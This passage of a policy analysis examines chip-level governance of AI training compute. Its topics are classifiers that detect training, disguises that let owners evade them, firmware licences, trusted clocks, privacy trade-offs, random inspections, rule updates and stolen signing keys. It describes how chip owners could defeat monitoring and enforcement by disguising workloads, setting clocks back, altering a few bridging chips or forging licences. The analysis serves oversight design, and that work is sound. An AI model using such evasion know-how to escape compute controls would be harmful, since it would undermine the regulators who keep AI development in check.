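|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy, with false alarms on 3.06% of other work | 43–87% detected for the hardest disguises, when new to the classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy on undisguised work | at least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | at least 96% of undisguised runs detected, with 1% false alarms | at least 87% of the best-hidden runs detected over a day, with 0.1% false alarms |

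An owner can also interfere with the measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that software under the owner's control normally reads the chip's counters and could report false or old values. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results hold only if hardware protects the readings, the classifier and the messages to the regulator. If the chip ran the classifier and enforced the cap itself, only the readings and the classifier would need protection.

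Local enforcement also gives the owner a copy of the classifier to study. In the last of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises with full knowledge of the previous round's classifier, and the best escaped it up to 94% of the time. After they retrained the classifier on examples of the new disguises, it caught all of them. A regulator who kept the classifier on a private server could retrain it without showing it to anyone. The manufacturer would have to send every owner new firmware to improve a classifier inside the chips, a weakness that Nvidia's mining limiter shared.

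Disguising training makes it less efficient, however. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28–69%. In small training experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the only disguise that defeated their method required 93–267% more computing to reach the same result. If that held for the 10²⁶ FLOP run, the developer would need between 62,000 and 118,000 chips instead of 32,000. Large runs may also be harder to hide, since Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips in one server.

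The two studies of electrical power are less useful for local enforcement because they rely on an inspector's instruments outside the chip. This removes the need to trust the owner's hardware, but it works by giving an outsider evidence about how the owner uses that hardware.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 chips that only serve users. At Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06%, the classifier would wrongly detect training on about 306 chips in any 30-second period. If errors occurred at random and each chip halted at its first alarm, a chip would run for about 16 minutes on average. In practice, errors probably cluster around certain programs, so some customers' chips would halt constantly and others hardly ever.

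Suppose 100 of the 10,000 chips are training a model. The classifier detects 98.9% of training, so it would flag about 99 of them. It would also flag about 303 of the other 9,900, so about three quarters of its alarms would be false.

A chip could avoid many random errors by waiting for several hours of evidence before acting, but this wouldn't help a customer whose program always resembles training. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm also triggers it. Even their false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean one false alarm a day if a regulator checked 1,000 data centres daily.

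An official could investigate an individual case where a classifier's result is uncertain. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers ask customers to declare what they are running, compare the declarations with the classifier's results, and follow up on uncertain ones. A chip acting alone can't ask the customer for an explanation.

### When much of a training run is inference

Even a perfect classifier would have trouble with reinforcement learning, because generating the answers the model learns from is inference. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that, with answers of up to about 16,000 tokens, generation took 91% of the training time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. The share rose above 95% when the limit was 32,000 tokens or more. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, 2026) reports lower shares for a 32-billion-parameter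 model, with 49% on ordinary requests and 58% when the answers were longer.

The share therefore varies a lot with the length of the answers and probably with the software. Even a classifier that labelled every moment correctly could label anywhere from half to nearly all of such a run as inference. If the developer generated the answers on separate chips, those chips would do no training.

Generation's share of the work in training depends on whether it is measured in operations or time. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the model trained once on every token it generated, generation would account for only a quarter of the operations. The share would be higher if the developer discarded many answers before training on them. A regulator would have to decide whether a training cap included generation. If it did, the chip would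 need some way to tell answers generated for training from those meant for users.

Computing done after training can also make a model more capable, for example by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this could make a model trained below a legal compute threshold as powerful as one trained above it. He also notes that many techniques of the time stopped helping beyond a certain amount of computing.

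*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's threshold, the lapsed US order and the UK's voluntary approach all leave out inference. In Ansari's example, an ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one attempt, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can make many. At the speed assumed earlier, about 320 chips could do the smaller training run in 90 days. A regulator could count inference too, but the cap would then restrict the ordinary service that the classifier was meant to protect.

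### Approved programs

A signed list of approved programs would avoid much of this guesswork. The chip would hash the program and the model and run them only if the hash was on the list, so an owner could not pass off a different model as the approved one. Scher and Thiergart describe a related check in which a FlexHEG processor compares the contents of the chip's memory with the owner's declared work.

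A list of approved programs would suit a company that runs one model on 10,000 chips for months. It would be a poor fit for research, because a team that tried 50 versions of a program in a day would need 50 approvals. The list also controls only what runs, not what people do with the results. A developer could use an approved model to generate training data for another model on chips without the list.

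### Why an expiry date needs a trusted clock

Suppose an operating licence expires on 31 March 2027. The chip can check that the authority signed that expiry date, but it also needs the current date. A server's owner normally controls its clock, so if the chip relied on that clock, the owner could keep using an expired licence.

A chip can't measure elapsed time just by counting clock cycles, because the count rises more slowly when the chip runs at lower speeds and stops when it is off. O'Gara and colleagues list running time and elapsed time as separate quantities that a chip could meter.

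One solution is a battery-powered clock in a protected part of the hardware. It wouldn't have to be very accurate. A clock that gained or lost 20 seconds in every million would be wrong by about ten minutes after a year, which hardly matters for a one-month licence. It is harder to keep the owner from changing the time and to decide what the chip should do when the battery fails.

Alternatively, the chip could request the time from a trusted server whenever it starts. The server would sign the current time together with a fresh random number from the chip. The chip would then keep time itself until the next restart. If the reply took ten seconds to arrive, the chip's clock would be at most ten seconds slow. This would need no battery, but the chip would have to reach the server after every restart.

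Petrie and Aarne include accurate timekeeping among the requirements for FlexHEG because some of its rules depend on time. These rules need protection against different kinds of tampering. An owner could extend an expiring licence by stopping the clock or setting it back. An owner with a binding commitment to limit training for six months could end it early by setting the clock forward. Setting the clock forward would also weaken a cap that resets every 90 days, because the owner would get each new allowance early.

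## What outsiders learn: privacy gained and evidence lost

When a chip requests the time from a trusted server, the server's operator can tell that a chip is on. Messages like this contain nothing about the owner's work, but their number and timing can reveal some of it. The table compares the designs described so far, with two forms of monitoring in the last rows.

| Design | What the chip or its owner sends out | Who receives it | What the recipient can infer |
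|---|---|---|---|
| Factory cap on link speed | nothing | nobody | nothing |
| Fixed pod | requests to replace failed chips, if the design allows them | the manufacturer | how often the chips fail |
| Encrypted links | requests for keys | the key supplier | which chips the owner wants to group |
| Firmware licence | chip identity numbers | the licensing authority | which chips are in use, and roughly how much |
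| Security blocks | a fresh random number from each block | the licensing authority | how many chips are in use, but not which |
| Princeton throttle | nothing | nobody | nothing |
| FlexHEG, enforcing a rule | nothing about the work | nobody | nothing about the work |
| FlexHEG, proving a claim | a signed statement | whoever requires the proof | what the statement says |
| Location lock | an anonymous request | operators of the reference servers | that some chip nearby is switched on |
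| Fleet Intelligence | serial numbers, network address, activity, energy use | Nvidia | roughly where the chips are and how much training they do |
| Renting from a cloud company | name, payment details, hardware and hours | the cloud company | who the customer is and the most computing it could have done |

An authority can count chips without identifying them. If each chip has 1,000 of Petrie's security blocks, the authority can divide the number of requests at each renewal by 1,000.

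### What licence renewals reveal

A firmware licence reveals more than the table suggests, because a busy chip needs new licences sooner than an idle one. Suppose each licence allows A clock cycles, and a chip runs at f cycles per second for a share u of the year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so:

licences used per year = f × u × 31.5 million ÷ A

The authority knows A because it wrote the licence, and it can look up f in the chip's specifications, so it can solve for u by counting the licences. With Petrie's sample licence of 10¹⁵ cycles, a chip that runs all year at 1.8 GHz uses about 57 licences. If an owner applies for only 28, the chip was probably on for about half the year.

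The authority can also calculate the most computing a company could have done. If each licence allows 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, as the sample licence does, a company that uses five licences on each of 10,000 H100s in a month can perform at most 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, the actual total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU's threshold.

The timing of applications can reveal still more. Chips that serve users probably start and stop at different times, so their renewals would be spread out. But if 10,000 chips begin a training run together with fresh licences, they all need new ones at the same time, every 6.4 days. The authority could work out the size of the run and date its start and end to within about a week. That information would be valuable to a competitor, and the chip maker would have it too if it distributed the licences.

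Estimates of use based on licence renewals can be wrong. Chips also use up licences while they wait for data or restart, so a cluster that often breaks down looks busier than it is. So does a cluster whose owner is saving licences for later. Renewals give an upper limit on use, and the authority can estimate actual use well only if it knows something about how the owner runs its chips.

The security researcher Rohlf (2024), who compares these schemes to the digital locks on films and music, expects licensed chips to report their usage to whoever granted the licence. Petrie's basic design doesn't require such reports, but licence renewals still reveal some of the same information.

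### Licences that reveal less

Larger licences would blur the picture, but they would also let a chip run for longer after a refusal:

| Running time per licence | Licences per year, chip always on | Licences per year, chip on half the time | Longest continuous running after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 | 183 | 1 day |
| 6.4 days | 57 | 28 | 6.4 days |
| 30 days | 12 | 6 | 30 days |
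| 1 year | 1 | one every two years | 1 year |

O'Gara and colleagues list the right licence size as an open question. No size both protects the owner's privacy and lets the authority stop the chip quickly, because a quick stop requires frequent renewals, which reveal more about how the chip is used.

Time-based licences don't reveal how heavily a chip is used. If every licence expires at the end of the month, idle and busy chips need new ones equally often, so the authority learns only how many chips the owner wants to keep ready. However, the chip needs a trusted clock, and the licence no longer limits how much work the chip does. Time-based licences would therefore be acceptable for disabling smuggled chips but couldn't cap the compute used in a training run.

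An owner could also apply for the same number of metered licences every month, however much it had used, and let the unused ones expire. This would hide the rate of use and still limit the total, though it too requires a clock. A bulk licence shared by all of an owner's chips would hide which of them were busy, but each chip would then need reliable usage figures from the others to calculate how much of the shared allowance was left.

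### What cloud companies already record

A developer that rents its chips gives away much more than this. *Governing Through the Cloud* sorts the information that cloud companies hold about customers, based on their privacy policies and on interviews with providers:

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can customers falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, network address | yes | much of it |
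| Hardware rented and hours used | yes | hardly, if at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | yes | partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | some do | partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and model settings | no | providers normally cannot inspect these |

Providers need most of these records for billing and maintenance, and would keep them even if every chip enforced the rules without reporting usage. Local enforcement therefore gives far more privacy to a company that owns its chips than to one that rents them.

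Providers can also keep records without reporting them. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends that providers often hold the details and release them only when the law requires it, for example under a warrant. Governments could receive anonymous totals and demand regular reports only about very large training runs. Under this system, most customers' details would be visible only to their provider.

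### The case for sending nothing

Any store of records can leak. O'Gara and colleagues warn that leaked details of one developer's breakthroughs could help its rivals catch up, and that even the fear of leaks could make developers rush and take less care over safety. Governments and armed forces that use AI chips would have even more to keep secret. Even a trustworthy monitoring agency would attract attackers.

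O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s for telephones and other communications equipment. Its built-in back door let government agencies listen to calls once they had established their authority to do so. People objected to the loss of privacy and to weaknesses in the technology, and the chip was never widely used. A chip that enforces a rule by itself avoids part of this objection, because no agency has to receive data about the owner's work.

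### When a broken rule looks like a working one

Suppose a rule stops each of a company's 10,000 chips after 10²¹ operations and reports nothing. The regulator receives no messages whether the rule works or the company has disabled it on every chip.

The defeat of Nvidia's mining limiter became public because the people who broke it offered their software to every miner. A company or government that wanted to train a forbidden model would have strong reason to keep its method secret. Rohlf expects such an adversary to find and use any flaw that exists, and to spend much more on the search than people spend on unlocking iPhones. A software flaw shared by all the chips would be the worst case, since one attack could unlock them all at little expense and might leave no physical damage for an inspector to find.

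Licensing gives outsiders a little more evidence. An owner who no longer needs licences might stop applying for them, and the authority would notice the drop. But the drop could also mean that the owner had switched the chips off or sold them, and a careful cheat would keep applying.

Wrongful blocking is just as hard to detect from outside. In the earlier example of a classifier meant to detect training, about three quarters of the alarms were false. An official who received those alarms as reports could investigate a sample and discover the problem. If the chips halted instead, the regulator would depend on complaints, which are a poor sample of the mistakes. A large cloud company can complain easily because it has lawyers and a contact at the ministry. A university laboratory might rewrite its program or buy a different chip instead of complaining, and if the chip had slowed down rather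 than stopped, the laboratory might blame its own code.

A chip could keep a signed record of each refusal, readable only by the chip's owner, who could use it in an appeal. The regulator would still learn only about the refusals that owners chose to disclose, but it would have reliable evidence about those.

### What reports are good for

*Governing Through the Cloud* gives three uses for records of computing. They show governments how demand for computing is changing and who has access to it, link customers to real companies and people, and help investigators after an accident. If an AI system caused financial losses, rental records could help a court establish who had developed it and when. A chip that had allowed the training run because it was under the limit would provide no such evidence.

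Regulators also need records to revise their thresholds. Ansari notes that the computing used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, which is a factor of 64 in three years. With usage reporting, officials can count how many runs fall just above or below a threshold and adjust it. If chips enforced a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP without reporting anything, officials would not know how many projects the cap had stopped.

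But developers can leave runs out of their reports, and even accurate reports can mislead. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, a language model trained with 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The analysis found that a developer could in theory present such a run as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP each. Every figure would be correct, but a regulator who relied on them would be worse informed than one who knew that the evidence was missing.

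### Checking the chip without watching the work

A regulator can recover some of the lost evidence without asking what owners compute. The simplest way is to buy chips anonymously from ordinary resellers and test them. This works well for checking whether the manufacturer built a factory cap properly, but it doesn't show what owners did to their chips afterwards.

Red-teaming, in which researchers try to break the mechanism, also tests the design. Petrie wants the researchers to be independent of chip makers, who have an interest in low costs and few disruptions, and suggests that chip makers pay rewards for any flaws found. CNAS proposed starting with a public prize for flaws in the security features of existing AI chips. An unclaimed prize would be only modest evidence of security, since a government that found a flaw would probably keep it secret for its own use.

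A regulator could check a particular owner's chips by requesting attestation of the firmware alone, without usage figures. This would show that each chip exists, was on at the time and has the rule installed. An owner with physical access to a chip might undermine this check, so Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, would combine remote attestation with physical inspections.

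#### One-word proofs

FlexHEG's proof that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP reveals slightly more, but it is still only a "yes". The run's exact compute stays private only if the regulator can't keep asking about different thresholds. If the true figure lay between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, ten well-chosen questions would narrow it down to within half a percent. To prevent this, the rule would have to fix the threshold in advance or let owners refuse further questions.

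#### Sealed logs

Shavit proposes a fuller record that inspectors would not normally see. At random moments, about once every ten days, the firmware would briefly freeze the chip and save a copy of the part of the model held in the chip's memory. The owner would keep this snapshot. The chip would keep only a hash of the snapshot, or sign the hash and send it to a server that the inspectors trust. An inspector could later demand the snapshot and use the hash to check that the owner had handed over the right one. The owner would also have to keep a record of the training data and settings, and prove that training with them would have produced the snapshot.

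The hash reveals almost nothing by itself, but the proof that follows could expose the owner's model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests running such checks in a data centre that both sides have verified, which could keep the underlying information private. Under a milder scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), devices approved by both sides would record a random sample of the data passing between parts of a cluster.

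Shavit would exempt some chips because the firmware can't easily recognise AI training, and the guarantee would not cover those chips. If logs can be opened only for cause and the chips report nothing else, the regulator may never find grounds for suspicion. Those grounds could come from a whistleblower, or from what Scher and Thiergart call power accounting, which compares a data centre's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. Otherwise inspectors would have to open some logs at random.

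### How many chips to inspect

In Shavit's version of an inspection, the inspector first checks that the chip's serial number matches the one requested, which shows that the owner hasn't sold the chip. The inspector then reads the log and looks for signs of tampering. Owners who don't want inspectors in their data centres could remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site.

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If a share q of a large stock has been altered, the chance that one randomly chosen chip is sound is 1 − q, and the chance that n chips are all sound is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, that last figure has to fall to 5%:

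n = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − q)

For q = 1% this gives 299 chips, and for q = 0.1% it gives 2,995. A convenient approximation is 3 ÷ q. The size of the stock hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The table applies the formula to a million H100s, assuming that the altered chips train for 90 days at 40% of peak speed:

| Share altered | Altered chips | Computing in 90 days (FLOP) | Chips to inspect for a 95% chance |
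|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | about 30 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 3.1 × 10²³ | about 30,000 |

Three hundred inspections would therefore probably expose a project several times larger than the EU threshold. A project the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 3,000 inspections to expose.

These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they recognised only half of the altered chips they examined, they would need twice as many inspections. If the alteration left no trace, no number of inspections would be enough. The inspectors must also choose the chips themselves from a complete list, so someone has to keep a register of who owns them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, but identifies chips already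 sold as a difficulty. Owners could keep their work private but would have to reveal how many chips they had.

Shavit extends the formula to sealed logs. A chip used in a forbidden run might not have saved a snapshot during it, so the formula multiplies the share of chips used in the run by the chance that such a chip saved one. With one snapshot every ten days on average, that chance is 95% over 30 days. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, a 90% chance of detecting a run of 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP within 30 days of its end requires about 3,000 inspections a year. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP requires only 60, because it has to use many more of the chips. The 90% chance applies only to runs that reach twice the legal limit, since a snapshot from the first half would not prove a violation.

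Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

### When a few altered chips are enough

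Inspecting a sample of chips works when a violation requires altering many of them. It works badly for limits on links between pods, because a few altered devices could connect the pods while every other chip passed inspection.

Consider a stock of 100,000 chips, and suppose that one altered chip in each pod is enough to connect it to the others:

| Violation | Altered chips | Chance that 300 inspections find one | Inspections for a 95% chance |
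|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling a limit on each of 32,000 chips | 32,000 | almost 100% | 8 |
| Joining 390 pods of 256 chips | 390 | 69% | about 770 |
| Joining 10 pods of 10,000 chips | 10 | 3% | about 26,000 |
| Joining 2 pods of 256 chips | 2 | 0.6% | about 78,000 |

Joining two small pods creates a cluster of only 512 chips, which a regulator might tolerate. Joining the ten large pods is a bigger problem, because ten altered chips could turn ten permitted clusters into one of the largest in the world. The bridge could also be a network card or switch, which inspectors would miss if they sampled only accelerators. They would do better to concentrate on the equipment at the edge of each pod, if they could identify the edge.

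### Three levels of adversary

How much the missing evidence matters depends on whether owners care about being caught. The CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, owners spend little on attacks and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend a great deal and don't mind being discovered.

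Firmware attestation and an occasional inspection would probably deter an ordinary cloud company, so a regulator could accept chips that don't report usage. An openly hostile owner would refuse inspections and send no honest reports, so the regulator loses little by not asking for reports. Only a limit the owner cannot bypass would work in that case.

The lack of reports matters most when a chip's owner is covert, meaning the owner will break the rule only if it can still appear to comply. Shavit's scheme assumes such an owner. A real chance of discovery would stop the owner, but a chip that sends nothing doesn't provide that chance unless someone inspects the chip.

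### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof

O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to alter it. Tamper-evident hardware can be altered, but an inspector can notice the alteration quickly and cheaply.

Ansari argues that tamper-evident hardware is the right standard. A state could probably alter some chips whatever the designers do, so the realistic aim is to ensure that tampering leaves traces. Ansari compares this to the IAEA, which tries to ensure that others find out if a country diverts nuclear material, rather than making diversion physically impossible. CNAS likewise thought tamper-evidence might be enough where occasional inspections are possible, and saw full tamper-proofing as a later step that would reduce the need for inspections.

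The standard would also be easier to reach, and some tamper-evident designs might not need a visit. O'Gara and colleagues describe enclosures with tiny manufacturing differences from which the chip derives a secret key. If someone damages the enclosure, the chip can no longer reconstruct the key or use it to sign statements. A regulator who required regular signed statements would notice when they stopped.

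Tamper-evidence only helps if someone inspects the chips. It suits a treaty between states that admit each other's inspectors, but does nothing about smuggled chips in a building that inspectors don't know about. It also doesn't protect against a weakness that was there from the start, because every chip inspected would look the same. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed ways of checking chips from design to production. They found that no single technique provides sufficient protection and recommend several layers of checks.

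### Can prevention replace a record?

The best argument for prevention is that some violations can't be undone, so a chip that stops them in time is more useful than any record of them. Shavit notes that once a developer has trained a forbidden model, people can copy it without detection and run it on consumer graphics cards. Even a perfectly accurate report that arrives after the training run would only help to punish the developer, not get the model back. Petrie and colleagues also see a use for enforced rules where the threat of punishment doesn't deter violations.

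The best argument for keeping a record is that nobody can rely on prevention without evidence that it works. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls built into chips can substitute for institutional enforcement. The CNAS proposal would combine the two. It would support the chips with ownership tracking and, where needed, inspections, and it would use operating licences partly against owners who refused a legally required check.

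Inspections and firmware attestation largely answer this objection, since they can show that a limit is intact without revealing anyone's work. They suit a fixed rule that everybody accepts, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size. But they can't show whether the limit is set at the right level. An inspector could confirm that all 10,000 of a company's chips obey a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP without knowing whether the company had trained something dangerous with a tenth of that.

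## Changing the rules after the chips are sold

Suppose regulators learn that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can be dangerous and decide to lower a cap of 10²⁶. If the cap is a reporting threshold, they can amend the rule, and once the amendment takes effect it applies to every company, whatever chips the company owns. But if the chips enforce the cap, regulators have to get the new limit onto every chip, including those whose owners would rather keep the old one.

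Ansari notes that Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act provides for updating its threshold but gives no formula, and that Erben and colleagues have recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly. In the United States, President Trump ended the reporting duty with a single order. A company can still break an amended law, but the amendment applies without any update to the company's hardware.

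### From fixed limits to expiring rules

The designs differ in what anyone can change after the sale and in how long an unwilling owner can hold out:

| Design | What can change after the sale | How long an unwilling owner can delay the change |
|---|---|---|
| Factory limit | nothing | for the life of the chip |
| Operating licence | the amount of work allowed | until the owner's current and saved licences run out |
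| Firmware with voluntary updates | anything the firmware controls | indefinitely |
| Ruleset that expires | anything the controlling processor can check | until the current version expires |

A licensing authority can change the computing allowance each time it issues a licence. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes governing AI agents this way. In each period, the people an agent affects would spend a special currency to support or oppose it, and the result would set the allowance in its next licence, up to a fixed safety ceiling. But a new licence can change only the allowance, so it can't make a chip that meters clock cycles count only those used for training. Petrie expects such finer controls to need another firmware update.

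New firmware can change what the chip measures and how it responds, if the owner installs it. Rollback protection doesn't force owners to update, and Petrie warns that a single flawed release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips that still run it.

Petrie and Aarne point out that voluntary updates are enough when a chip only proves claims, because the proof shows which version of the rules the chip applied. A regulator can reject proofs based on an old version. For rules that the chip enforces, they suggest putting a minimum version number in each operating licence. The chip would stop if it went too long without a licence, or if its firmware was older than the licence required.

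### Compulsory updates every three months

FlexHEG's designers would make updates compulsory. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, the guarantee processor would block the accelerator unless the owner had installed an update in the last three months. Each update could set a new interval. Aarne and Petrie suggest an interval of about one month at first, when bugs are most likely, and a longer one as the firmware matures. They might shorten the interval again if AI began to develop too fast for the rules.

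With a three-month update interval, a developer that had just updated its chips could start a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the day regulators announced a lower cap and finish at about the time the chips had to apply it. In the earlier example, 32,000 H100s could complete such a run in 90 days. With a one-month interval, the developer would need about 96,000 chips to finish in time.

Short intervals are harder on owners who follow the rules, because any chip that misses an update stops. If each quarterly update failed to install on 0.5% of a company's 10,000 chips, 50 chips would stop every quarter, along with any training run that depended on them. Firmware updates usually require a restart, so any run longer than three months would have to pause at least once. Data centres with no outside connection would have to bring in each update by hand or use a data diode, a link that physically carries data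 in only one direction. Petrie and Aarne suggest diodes for delivering frequent licences, since no data can leak out through them.

#### When the signers disagree

If rival states have to agree on every update, a failed negotiation could stop all the chips at once when the current ruleset expires. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, all the approvers (probably a few major states or blocs) must sign a new ruleset, but a majority can extend the current one. Without that option, any approver could demand concessions by refusing to sign. In the worst case, a state that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could let the ruleset expire and stop everyone else's chips.

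Extensions create a problem of their own. Suppose there are three approvers:

- If one signature is enough for an extension, a bloc could agree to a stricter ruleset in public and secretly extend the old one for some of its own data centres.
- If an extension takes two signatures, no bloc can do this alone, but two of them can threaten to shut down the third.

Aarne and Petrie propose keeping each approver's private key inside a FlexHEG device that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research. Chips could also attest to their firmware version, but a state could claim to have lost the chips still running the old version.

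Petrie and Aarne would require a supermajority to replace the whole system but let a smaller majority adjust a number within an agreed range. Lowering a cap from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP could then be fairly quick, while changing the definition of training would take longer.

### Why nobody can reliably repair a baseline ruleset

A baseline ruleset, which keeps some computing available when everything else has expired, would make a missed update much less harmful. It only protects owners if nobody can withdraw it. But anyone who could force repairs to the baseline could also remove it, because a signature check doesn't distinguish an update that fixes a bug from one that removes a right.

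Suppose the baseline allows any work on clusters of up to 64 chips, and a bug lets much larger clusters pass as small ones. Even if the developers published a fix the same day, an owner who wanted to exploit the bug would not install it. They would let the main ruleset expire and stay on the faulty baseline for as long as the chips lasted.

Petrie and Aarne would discourage owners from staying on the baseline by having it slow the chip down. Newer devices could add to the pressure. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar arrangement in which chips with current firmware won't share advanced models with chips that can't prove they have it. Neither measure would stop an owner who already had everything needed for a forbidden training run.

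### The chips already in use

A rule that depends on new circuits doesn't apply to chips made before them. AI would keep changing during the five and a half to eight years that CNAS allows for developing the circuits and getting them into wide use. The computing used in the largest training runs doubles about every six months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which Aarne and Petrie cite, estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

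| Time since the designers chose a cap | Computing in the largest runs | Computing needed for the same performance |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months (fastest development) | 8 times as much | about a fifth |
| 4 years (slowest development) | 256 times | 1/64 |
| 5.5 years (fastest wide deployment) | about 2,000 times | about 1/300 |
| 8 years (slowest wide deployment) | about 65,000 times | about 1/4,000 |

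Neither trend is likely to last eight years, so the lower rows mainly illustrate the risk of building a fixed cap into the chip. Even after four years, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow a model that would have needed 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP when the designers chose the cap.

The stock of unrestricted chips would also grow during development. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. At that rate, it would grow 3.5-fold if development took 18 months and 28-fold if it took four years. If every chip sold after that had the new circuits and growth continued at the same rate, the older chips' share of computing power would fall below 4% within another four years.

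A small share can still be a lot of computing. If the older chips were equivalent to 10 million H100s and none of them broke down, they could do about 300 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips stop being useful for the most advanced models after 2.7 to 3.9 years, but this is reassuring only if the rule is meant to control those models. If the aim is to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, the old chips matter until they fail, and better algorithms make them more dangerous every year. Petrie and Aarne accept that no version of their scheme avoids this.

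A firmware update could reach some of these chips, but a reporting law could cover all of them at once. The supply of new chips may also become harder to control. Ansari warns that governments can impose hardware rules only while a few companies make advanced chips, and that this period may last only about as long as it takes to develop the mechanisms. Petrie and colleagues add that a state with its own factories could gradually leave an agreement by making chips without the guarantee processor.

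### Stolen and lost signing keys

Every design that accepts signed messages depends on somebody keeping a private key secret. A thief could use the licensing authority's key to issue unlimited licences, or the manufacturer's key to sign firmware with no limits. Petrie notes that a dishonest employee could also sign such firmware without stealing the key. Backup copies protect an authority against losing its key, but they also give thieves more opportunities to steal it.

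Requiring several signatures reduces both risks. Suppose three regulators each hold a key and a licence needs any two signatures. If each key independently has a 1% chance of being stolen and a 1% chance of being lost in a year, the chance of two being stolen is about 0.03%, as is the chance of two being lost, compared with 1% for each risk with a single key. Petrie also recommends storing keys in certified security hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips. The batches would have to be fairly small. If an authority divided a million chips into 20 batches, one stolen key would unlock 50,000 chips, more than enough for the 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. With 100 batches, it would unlock 10,000.

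Recovering from a theft depends on where the public key is stored. In Petrie's firmware design, the authority's public key is part of the firmware, so an update can replace it. Nvidia also lists key revocation, which makes a chip stop trusting a key, as a feature of one H100 model. But an owner with forged licences has no reason to install the update. Firmware that stops working after three months would solve this problem, because the forged licences would become useless then too, unless the thief can also sign updates or extensions.

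Petrie fixes the public key in the circuit of the security blocks, so nobody can configure the chip with the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. The authority can't replace the key either, so if someone stole the matching private key, the chips would accept forged licences for the rest of their working lives.

### Algorithms that age

A signature scheme can also fail without theft, if someone finds a way to forge signatures from the public key alone. This became a more pressing concern on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published research, done with one of its AI models, on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main standards meant to resist quantum computers. Dille and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* that the findings are theoretical and don't threaten current systems. NIST (2026), the US agency responsible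 for those standards, said on 3 December that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards.

On 2 December US agencies issued a separate warning about cryptography already in use. They said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected some current systems but posed no "immediate and widespread threat", Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*, for The Record. The National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to quantum-resistant methods. It told them to remove several unapproved algorithms, including some that companies widely use to sign software, but did not say that anyone had broken them. A British official confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's published work, but would not name the algorithms, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption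 threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

Outside experts suspect that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common size, are weak, but no government has confirmed this. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) traces the suspicion to one cryptographer's reading of the NSA's guidance and to an unnamed source who told the security expert Bruce Schneier that one such curve was "broken". Cryptographers use that word more loosely than most people do.

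The suspicion matters here because the main version of Petrie's security block checks elliptic-curve signatures. If a manufacturer had built a million chips that relied on such a curve and an attack on it became practical, one successful calculation could reveal the private key for every chip with the same public key. All the blocks on a chip would accept the same forged signature. Ansari, citing an industry group, notes that replacing an outdated algorithm in hardware means replacing the hardware. The NSA warned that organisations buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection might face "costly hardware replacement".

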